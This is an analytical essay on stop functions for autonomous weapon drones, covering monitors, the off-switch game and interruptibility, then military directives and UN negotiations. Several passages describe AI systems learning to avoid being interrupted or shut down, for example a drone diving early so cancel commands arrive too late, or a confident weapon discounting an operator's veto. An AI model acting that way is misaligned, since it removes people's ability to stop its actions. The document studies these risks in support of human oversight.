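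Tests of whether a detector can recognise unfamiliar objects can mislead. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector that scored 0.326 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. The testers had included the supposedly unfamiliar class in the training data, so the detector lost marks for correctly treating it as familiar. The usual tests, which take familiar and unfamiliar pictures from separate collections, seem to avoid this error, but an army could easily make it when dividing its own drone footage into familiar and unfamiliar vehicles.

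Even a perfect detector would let the drone attack a farmer's pickup if soldiers drive the same model, because both trucks match the training pictures equally well.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Software that steers a drone and recognises targets is too complex for anyone to check in every case. Engineers can leave it in control but add a short program that monitors it and takes over when it is close to breaking a fixed limit. Aviation engineers call this run-time assurance. Since 2014 the US Air Force has used such a system on its F-16 fighters. It predicts the aircraft's path and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

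Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a similar structure for robots, in which a trigger replaces the robot's own behaviour with a fixed policy. The trigger may be an automatic check that the robot is at the edge of a cliff, or a signal from a person, and the policy may make the robot step back or stop moving. On a weapon, the monitor and the cancel command could therefore share one override, which would still work when the recognition software was wrong.

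A monitor works well for measurable limits such as area and time, but it has to act before the weapon crosses them. The drone in the time budget flies at 40 metres per second, takes one second to respond and needs 50 metres to turn away. If its position estimate could be off by 20 metres, the monitor must take over at least 110 metres before the boundary (40 + 50 + 20). Commanders therefore lose the use of a strip at least 110 metres wide just inside the boundary, which will matter little in open country but a good deal in a town.

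The monitor can also check the conditions in which the recognition software is working. It can measure contrast in the camera picture and forbid attacks when fog has removed most of it, though it cannot tell a tank from a bus. This check does not rely on the software's confidence, which stayed too high in the tests by Lehmann and colleagues.

A monitor can sometimes stop a confident misidentification. Suppose the order covers tanks with hulls about seven metres long, and the drone can work out an object's length by measuring its distance. The monitor could refuse an attack on a 12-metre bus even if the recognition software gave "tank" a score of 99.9 per cent. It would still allow an attack on a seven-metre civilian lorry that the software mistook for a tank. More such tests would catch more errors, but they would turn the monitor into a second recognition system, just as hard to check as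 the first.

The monitor also needs its own sensors. If it shares a satellite receiver with the steering software, an enemy who sends false position signals misleads both, and the drone can attack outside its area while every check shows it is inside. A faulty sensor can also cause false stops, so commanders may want a battleshort that overrides the monitor. Such an override is easier to justify on a ship's gun than on an attack drone.

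### The off-switch game

A weapon that can still reach its operator can let the operator decide whether to attack or hold fire. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine gains by deferring to a person in this way. The machine in the model aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

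Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, with 0 for switching off. Acting at once is worth the average value, E[*U*]. A person who judges perfectly allows the action only when *U* is positive, so deferring to that person is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. The machine's gain from deferring is the difference between this and its best alternative:

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The gain is never negative, because the person removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones. It is zero if the machine is certain that the action is good or certain that it is bad.

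Suppose striking a combatant is worth +10 and striking a civilian −100. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the target is a combatant, striking at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Deferring to a person who stops every attack on a civilian and allows every attack on a combatant has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

| Estimated chance of a combatant | Strike at once | Hold fire | Defer to a perfect judge | Gain from deferring |
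|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 9.89 | 0 | 9.99 | 0.10 |

Suppose the real chance is still 90 per cent, but the software wrongly estimates 99.9 per cent. By its calculation, deferring gains only 0.10 before any loss from delay. If waiting for an answer loses 0.5, perhaps because the target may drive off, the software values deferring at 9.49, less than the value it gives to striking, so the weapon strikes. The strike is really worth −1, whereas waiting would have been worth 8.5. With these values, the weapon strikes without asking whenever its estimate, *p*, is above 99.5 per cent, because the expected harm to civilians, 100 × (1 − *p*), is then less than the 0.5 lost by waiting.

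The operator will also make mistakes. If the operator catches half of the weapon's errors and never blocks a correct attack, deferring in the 90 per cent case is worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 4, which is still better than the 0 from holding fire. If the operator caught fewer than one error in ten, the value of deferring would be negative, and the weapon should hold fire without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error differently. The person allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. Such a person errs mostly when little is at stake. With β = 10 and the same values, the person would block about 27 per cent of attacks on combatants but allow only about one in 22,000 attacks on civilians. This greatly underestimates how often a drone operator would allow an attack on civilians. An operator who lets a drone hit a bus does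 so because the bus looks like a lorry, and having more passengers aboard does not make that mistake less likely.

They also derive the gain when the machine's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty, σ², and with how closely the person's choices follow the real value. The second is what the machine would lose if those corrections were random. As σ² approaches zero, the first term disappears and only the loss remains, so if the machine is certain, deferring is best only when the person never makes mistakes.

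Later analyses support the link between a machine's uncertainty and its willingness to be switched off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) finds that a machine has less reason to let a person switch it off when the machine is too certain and the person is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the person is imperfect, a machine that leaves its off switch alone must be uncertain.

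A weapon that is highly confident in its target may also discount a cancellation after receiving it. Suppose an operator vetoes half of the mistaken attacks and one in ten of the correct ones. If the drone's estimate that its target was correct was 90 per cent before the veto, Bayes' rule lowers it to 64 per cent, below the 90.9 per cent threshold. If its estimate was 99.9 per cent, the veto lowers it only to 99.5 per cent. That calculation implies that the operator has almost certainly made a mistake and that the drone should strike anyway. A weapon should therefore treat a cancellation as binding, and the simple monitor is a good place to enforce this because it contains no estimate that could outweigh the operator's command.

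Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies reduces its usefulness, especially when it has many actions to choose from. Their game also models a single decision in which the person is the machine's only further source of information, whereas a real drone can often learn more by circling again.

Designers of current weapons settle most of this in advance, when they choose between human approval and human supervision. The game is still useful to them because it shows that an overconfident estimate makes human approval look like a waste of time.

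### Training that does not teach a system to avoid interruption

A system that learns by trial and error might learn to avoid being stopped. Reinforcement learning rewards software for good results and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, people shut the robot down and carry it indoors. These shutdowns make the average reward for going outside lower than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay in, although its owners care more about the boxes outside.

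A drone rewarded for destroying vehicles could similarly learn to dive early, or from behind a hill, so that cancel commands arrive too late. In 2023 a colonel described a thought experiment in which a simulated US Air Force drone killed its operator, and news outlets reported it as a simulation that had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* explains that nobody had run the simulation.

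A system is safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as it would if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. This depends on how the system learns. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, a cancellation forces an action worth 0, and the system values future rewards at 0.9 of present ones. Q-learning, a common method, credits the current action with 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it always uses the value of the best next action. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the next action actually taken, so it credits the current action with 0 after each cancellation, and the system learns to avoid situations in which people cancel. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, though a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

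Their proof for Q-learning depends on assumptions that a weapon in use would break:

- The reward is correct, so an interruption says nothing about whether the goal was wrong.
- The system can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible events such as a crash or a death.
- The system tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- Interruptions sometimes fail during training, and become certain only in the limit.

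The last assumption is the strangest for a safety device because it allows interruptions to fail. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, an interruption takes effect with probability 1 − 1/log *t* after *t* steps, so after a million steps it would still fail about 7 per cent of the time. That failure rate is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on an armed drone. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, also object that developers have to find a suitable schedule by experiment. They propose that the stop button should switch the system's sensors and controls to a simulation, where the system keeps collecting rewards while a person steers the real machine.

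A weapon that does not learn in use cannot learn during a mission to avoid cancellation. Riedl and Harrison tested this in a small simulated world where an agent earned points for standing on one square and a simulated human sometimes pressed a stop button. An agent trained without interruptions earned 9,967 points when nobody stopped it. When interruptions began after training ended, it earned 5,655 and did not try to disable the button.

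But a weapon with fixed software can still have habits from earlier training. Its developers may have trained it in a simulator that included cancellations, or may retrain it between missions on recordings of past attacks. If they count each cancelled attack as a failure, the next version may learn to avoid cancellation. Deleting the cancelled attacks from the training data does not solve this, because, as Orseau and Armstrong note, removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias. To look for the habit, testers could run the same software in simulation with and without a working cancel link and check whether it flies differently. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a simple test like this, in which an agent can take a longer path to a button that disables interruptions.

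Safe interruptibility also has a drawback when the operator cancels an attack because the system misidentified its target. If a drone mistakes a bus for a target and doesn't learn from the cancellation, it will choose the same bus again. Developers can avoid this by using a labelled picture of the bus to correct the recognition software, while keeping the cancelled attack out of the rewards that shape how the drone flies.

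## What law and military rules require of the stop function

A drone can pass every check in its software and still attack a civilian bus, and the law of war requires people to call off such an attack. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, as a hospital does. They must also do so if the attack may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

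The crew who steered their bomb away from a church in Serbia in 1999 did what the article requires. A commander who sees one person walking past an ammunition lorry may not have to cancel, because the expected harm may not be excessive. Suspending the attack is enough when the danger is temporary, so a drone could circle until a school bus has driven past. A cancel command suits suspension better than a kill switch does, because the weapon has to stay usable.

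### Who has to notice

Article 57 does not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to call off the attack. On that reading, an analyst who sees a child on the video but cannot stop the missile has no duty under this clause, though the analyst's warning could still make the danger apparent to someone who can stop it.

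With an autonomous weapon, there may be no person who notices the mistake. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the operator may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. The drone's camera may have a clear picture of the bus, but the law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines", as *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the Geneva draft of 18 December 2025, confirms. If nobody sees the picture, the mistake has not become apparent to anyone who has to act on it.

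Read alone, the clause would let an army avoid the duty to cancel mistaken attacks by leaving the video link off its drones. Other parts of Article 57 make this harder by requiring attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify targets, and take feasible precautions when they choose a weapon. A commander who sends a drone to a busy road without any means of watching it can breach these duties.

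In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, the ICTY asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, with the information available, would have expected the attack to cause excessive harm. By analogy, an operator who ignored a bus on the screen could not argue that the mistake never became apparent. The test is weaker against a commander who had no screen, because it depends on the information that commander had.

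### Whether the law demands a cancel function

Lawyers can read Article 57 as requiring care before launch, and cancellation only where somebody is able to cancel. Armies have fired shells, unguided rockets and missiles such as the Javelin for decades without means of recalling them, and states do not treat these weapons as unlawful because they cannot be recalled. The British declaration supports this reading, since under it a person has no duty to stop an attack without the practical possibility of doing so.

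The opposing argument is that an army cannot meet its duty to cancel attacks if it buys weapons that nobody can call off. The strongest support for this argument is the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing a weapon. If a commander has two drones that would do the job equally well, and only one can be called off, using the other is hard to defend. But this does not make the other drone illegal, and a commander who has nothing else may be able to use it lawfully in an empty area.

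The comparison with shells also gets weaker the longer a weapon stays in the air. Suppose civilian vehicles enter a target area at random, on average once an hour. The chance that one arrives during a shell's one-minute flight is under 2 per cent. Over the two and a half hours for which a Harpy can search, it is about 92 per cent (1 − e^(−2.5)). Precautions before launch therefore cover very little of what can go wrong with the Harpy, though they cover most of the risk with a shell.

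The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that Singapore's delegate raised the same difficulty during a debate about definitions in Geneva on 1 September 2026. He said that a state can set limits on a mission but can never determine the exact circumstances of an attack, which depend on the weather and the enemy's actions.

The duty to suspend also depends on what counts as "an attack". If the attack begins when the commander launches a drone to search a valley, the duty applies throughout the search, and news of refugees on the road is enough to trigger it. If each dive is a separate attack, the duty may arise only seconds before impact. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which leaves unclear when the attack begins for a weapon that searches first and strikes later.

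Article 57 is best read as not requiring a cancel function in every weapon. If a commander sends a weapon without one where civilians are likely to appear, its absence counts against the commander, who must also limit the area and time of the weapon's use more strictly.

### States outside the protocol

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, China, Ukraine and Britain. The United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Türkiye and Iran have not. Customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as binding, still applies to them. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law includes a softer form of the duty to cancel, which requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. The US military's Law of War Manual likewise treats cancelling an attack in response to new information as a feasible precaution.

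The word "feasible" in the customary rule matters for a weapon without a link, because its operators cannot feasibly cancel the attack after launch. Custom therefore supports a duty to build in a cancel function even less than the treaty does. The remaining precaution is to choose another weapon or another place.

Non-parties are careful not to take on more obligations. On the evening the Geneva group adopted its 2026 text, Türkiye's delegate said that phrases with "must" reflect only obligations each state already has, according to a United Nations transcript. She added that accepting these phrases did not mean recognising them as settled customary law, and that no reference to human control required constant, direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use.

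### What the American directive requires

The United States has its own rules, set out in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Several provisions concern stopping a weapon, and each leaves a gap.

| Subject | Requirement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the mission | End the engagement, or obtain operator input, if the weapon cannot finish within the intended time, area and other constraints | The weapon hits a bus inside the time and area |
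| Controls | Clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions | The operator can switch functions off only before launch |
| AI capabilities | The ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour | Nobody notices the behaviour before impact |
| Review before fielding | Proof that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour | The weapon makes more mistakes before the correction arrives |

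The first requirement limits the time and area of an attack but does not cover whether the weapon identifies its target correctly. A drone ordered to attack armour in area A before 06:40 stays within those limits even if it destroys a school bus there at 06:20.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI come closest to requiring a general stop function, because they call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system. Since they are principles for AI, they may not apply to a gun that follows fixed radar rules. They also set no time limit, so operators who withdrew a faulty drone model the day after it hit a bus would have shown the ability to deactivate it.

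The directive also defines "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which let operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But its definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons without this supervision, so a weapon that nobody can override is still permissible.

Human supervision mostly affects how much review a weapon needs. Supervised weapons do not need senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at objects. An unsupervised drone that attacks lorries needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in urgent cases. The review is a real obstacle, but the officials have to verify that the weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before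 launch.

The directive's definition of failure explains the gap most clearly. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and the definition expressly rules out seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. A duty to keep a human able to cancel every attack would forbid fire-and-forget weapons and stop many others whenever an enemy jammed the link, which the department was not willing to accept.

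### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The first version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) says that testing and training "will ensure" that weapons work as anticipated, finish engagements in time or break them off, and are robust enough to minimise failures. The 2023 version says that they "will provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will do this.

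The new wording is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to deceive it. Ruling out rare errors takes thousands of test identifications, but the directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence, so reviewers can accept far fewer. The change is also incomplete, since the 2023 section on testing still gives its purpose as "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated.

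Other changes in the 2023 version tightened some rules and loosened others. It extended the duty to break off to cover more than time limits, and it added a requirement that developers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. The 2012 version barred officials from waiving the legal review even in an emergency. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews.

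The 2012 version also required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon, one that attacks only targets an operator has selected, would not start choosing its own targets if it was on an unmanned platform and lost communications. The corresponding paragraph of the 2023 version has no such rule. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. The practical effect may be small, because under both versions a drone that chose its own targets when jammed would need senior approval. But the 2023 version leaves it to reviewers to decide which fallback behaviour is acceptable, which the 2012 rule had specified for designers.

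Until the department issues its pending revision, the 2023 version stands.

### Deveraux's argument for looking before launch

Brennan Deveraux of the US Army War College has proposed what the revision should contain. His central claim in *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026) is that policy must not fixate on what an operator can or cannot do after activating a weapon. In his view, people always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He quotes Joseph Chapa, an Air Force officer, who says that whether a human is in the loop depends on where we draw the loop.

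Deveraux observes that the directive has a long procedure for developing these weapons and little guidance for the commander who has to decide whether to launch one. He would fill the gap in four ways:

- Armed forces would train and certify the people who plan for and use autonomous weapons.
- A lawful planning process by certified staff would count as the human judgment needed to launch, as it does for other destructive munitions, and commanders would not hold the authority at needlessly high levels.
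- Planners would work through a checklist of restrictions for each mission, covering matters such as the types of target.
- Commanders would answer for unintended engagements, with set procedures for investigation and perhaps a shared database of mishaps like the one for aviation safety.

The strikes in Minab and Kabul support his view. The people who could have called them off apparently saw no reason to, so better checks before launch would have helped more than a better way to cancel.

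Deveraux's argument is weaker when something changes after launch. A commander cannot learn from a certificate or checklist that a bus will turn into the road twenty minutes later. He cites mines and other older weapons as precedents for attacks without direct supervision, but a mine stays where soldiers put it, and minefields have killed civilians for decades after wars ended. An army can also both certify its planners and fit a wave-off, and a planner who knows that the weapon accepts a cancel command can lawfully accept more uncertainty at launch.

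His accountability proposals would improve the stop function. A shared database of mishaps would show commanders when several units had cancelled attacks for the same reason, and they need that information to suspend a faulty recognition program across a fleet.

### What auditors found in practice

If the safeguards are mostly in development and planning, they depend on people carrying them out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on this on 14 October 2026. According to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the GAO surveyed 10 officials working on 10 of more than 300 AI projects. The projects include software that identifies targets automatically.

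| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 of 10 |
| Posts filled, as of February, in the division that manages education on the tenets | 3 of 10 |

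Operators can disengage a misbehaving system only if somebody notices the problem. Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before fielding for weapons that go through the senior review. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to fill the posts and define the oversight office's duties more clearly, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

This evidence is modest because the survey covered only ten projects, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The GAO did not test whether anyone could cancel an attack. The six tenets come from a 2021 memo, and the GAO's review director said they were not rules. Still, several projects lacked what Deveraux would rely on. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that moving too slowly is a greater risk to the country than "imperfect alignment", so the department is unlikely to slow projects down to fix this.

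### What "and/or" permits

The Geneva draft of December 2025 has a clause about stopping. States "should ensure" that lethal autonomous weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" that they incorporate mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The slash makes a large difference, as four versions of the same attack drone show:

| Drone | Operator can stop it | It stops itself | Satisfies the clause |
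|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link and a 40-minute self-destruct timer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radio link, no timer | Yes | No | Yes |
| No antenna, 40-minute timer | No | Yes | Yes |
| No antenna, no timer | No | No | No |

If a drone with a self-destruct timer but no antenna mistakes a bus for a lorry ten minutes after launch, nobody can stop it. It still satisfies the clause, because it would have destroyed itself half an hour later. A drone with a link but no timer can be stopped remotely, but jamming can leave it armed in a field. Requiring both a link and a timer would address both weaknesses, except when the link fails during the attack.

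Some states have reasons to want the choice, because a rule requiring deactivation would exclude weapons that may be unable to receive any signal, such as a torpedo or a drone deep in a jammed area. The alternative is reasonable for a short flight over open sea, but the clause does not limit it to such cases.

Even the demand for timely deactivation is vague. "Timely" could mean before the weapon hits the wrong target or before it hits another one. "Deactivation" also covers a kill switch, and an operator may hesitate longer to disable a drone completely than to call off its attack.

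"Self-deactivation" may be an even weaker requirement. Under an older mine protocol to the same convention, a munition self-deactivates when an essential component, such as its battery, is irreversibly exhausted. If diplomats kept that meaning, a drone with a non-rechargeable battery might comply by running out of power, with its explosive intact.

The mines protocol also shows that states can set exact limits on failure rates. No more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. With a backup that deactivates the rest, no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. The Geneva draft sets no comparable limit on how often a stop function may fail.

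Other clauses in the draft would prevent more mistakes than the stop clause. Under them, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and should restrict these weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter. The draft would also prohibit using the weapons if the user cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. These limits are the main protection for a drone without an antenna, because the stop clause adds little.

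### The text of September 2026

The expert group met for the last time under its old mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to the document list of UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, the chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. He had already removed a paragraph on refraining from making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had, so he left the paragraph for later negotiations.

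On 4 September Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the draft's points about the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon and about allowing only humans to change its targets and mission. The UN group adopted its final report by consensus that night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the last-minute losses and does not mention deactivation among them. This suggests that some form of the clause survived, though Human Rights Watch does not quote its wording or say whether it still contains "and/or".

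Human Rights Watch reports other cuts that affect a stop function. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed the December draft's explicit references to design and development. An army cannot add an antenna or a wave-off function when it activates a drone, so a text that covers only use comes too late to influence the design. The final version also dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, so it would treat a cancel command that works half the time the same as one that nearly always works.

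The report affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgment and control, and it restricts weapons that cannot comply. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that the United States sought flexibility in the parts on human judgment. France saw the text as a collection of elements for a possible instrument rather than a treaty, and Switzerland called the 3 September draft a minimum basis for going further.

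For drones in Ukraine, the definition of which weapons the text covers may matter more than any of this. The chair explained that the text covers a weapon if the operator picks a class of targets, but not if the operator picks a specific target or group. Norway's delegate gave the examples of an enemy vehicle with a known licence plate and one convoy on one road. Drones with target lock, which finish an attack on an object the operator has chosen, would therefore probably fall outside the text, including any clause about stopping.

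Israel's delegate defended that outcome, arguing that people make the critical judgment when they determine the specific target. Norway wanted the exclusion to apply only if the operator had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. Norway's argument is stronger for anyone worried about misidentification, because an operator who locks onto a lorry has not judged whether to strike if a bus pulls up beside it after the link fails.

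### The review conference and the case for binding rules

The convention's parties met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. Seven countries, publicly led by Brazil, proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

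The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate says "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year", in a report carried by WFTV as *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

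The Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest. The restrictions it proposes include human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would prohibit any autonomous weapon that humans cannot meaningfully control. Both groups' strongest argument about the stop function is that the duty to cancel an attack under Article 57 depends on somebody noticing the mistake, and only a rule on supervision guarantees that somebody is there to notice it.

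Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians and weapons that cannot distinguish them from soldiers, so states that consider it sufficient can reasonably argue that a new treaty would not make such attacks any more illegal. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, which a government can adapt as weapons change. A binding duty to supervise weapons would also most constrain the armies that obey it, especially where the enemy jams their communication links. But each government decides how strict its own guidelines are, and the American guidelines permit weapons that nobody can override.

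A binding treaty would help only if its wording were tighter than the December draft's. If states made the draft's clause compulsory without changing its "and/or", a drone with a timer and no antenna would still be legal. To address misidentification, a treaty would have to require a cancel command that works until a stated point before impact wherever civilians might be present, and restrict weapons without one to areas with no civilians.

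Supporters could also avoid the consensus rule by negotiating such a treaty outside the convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither Russia, whose drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, nor the United States joined either of those treaties.
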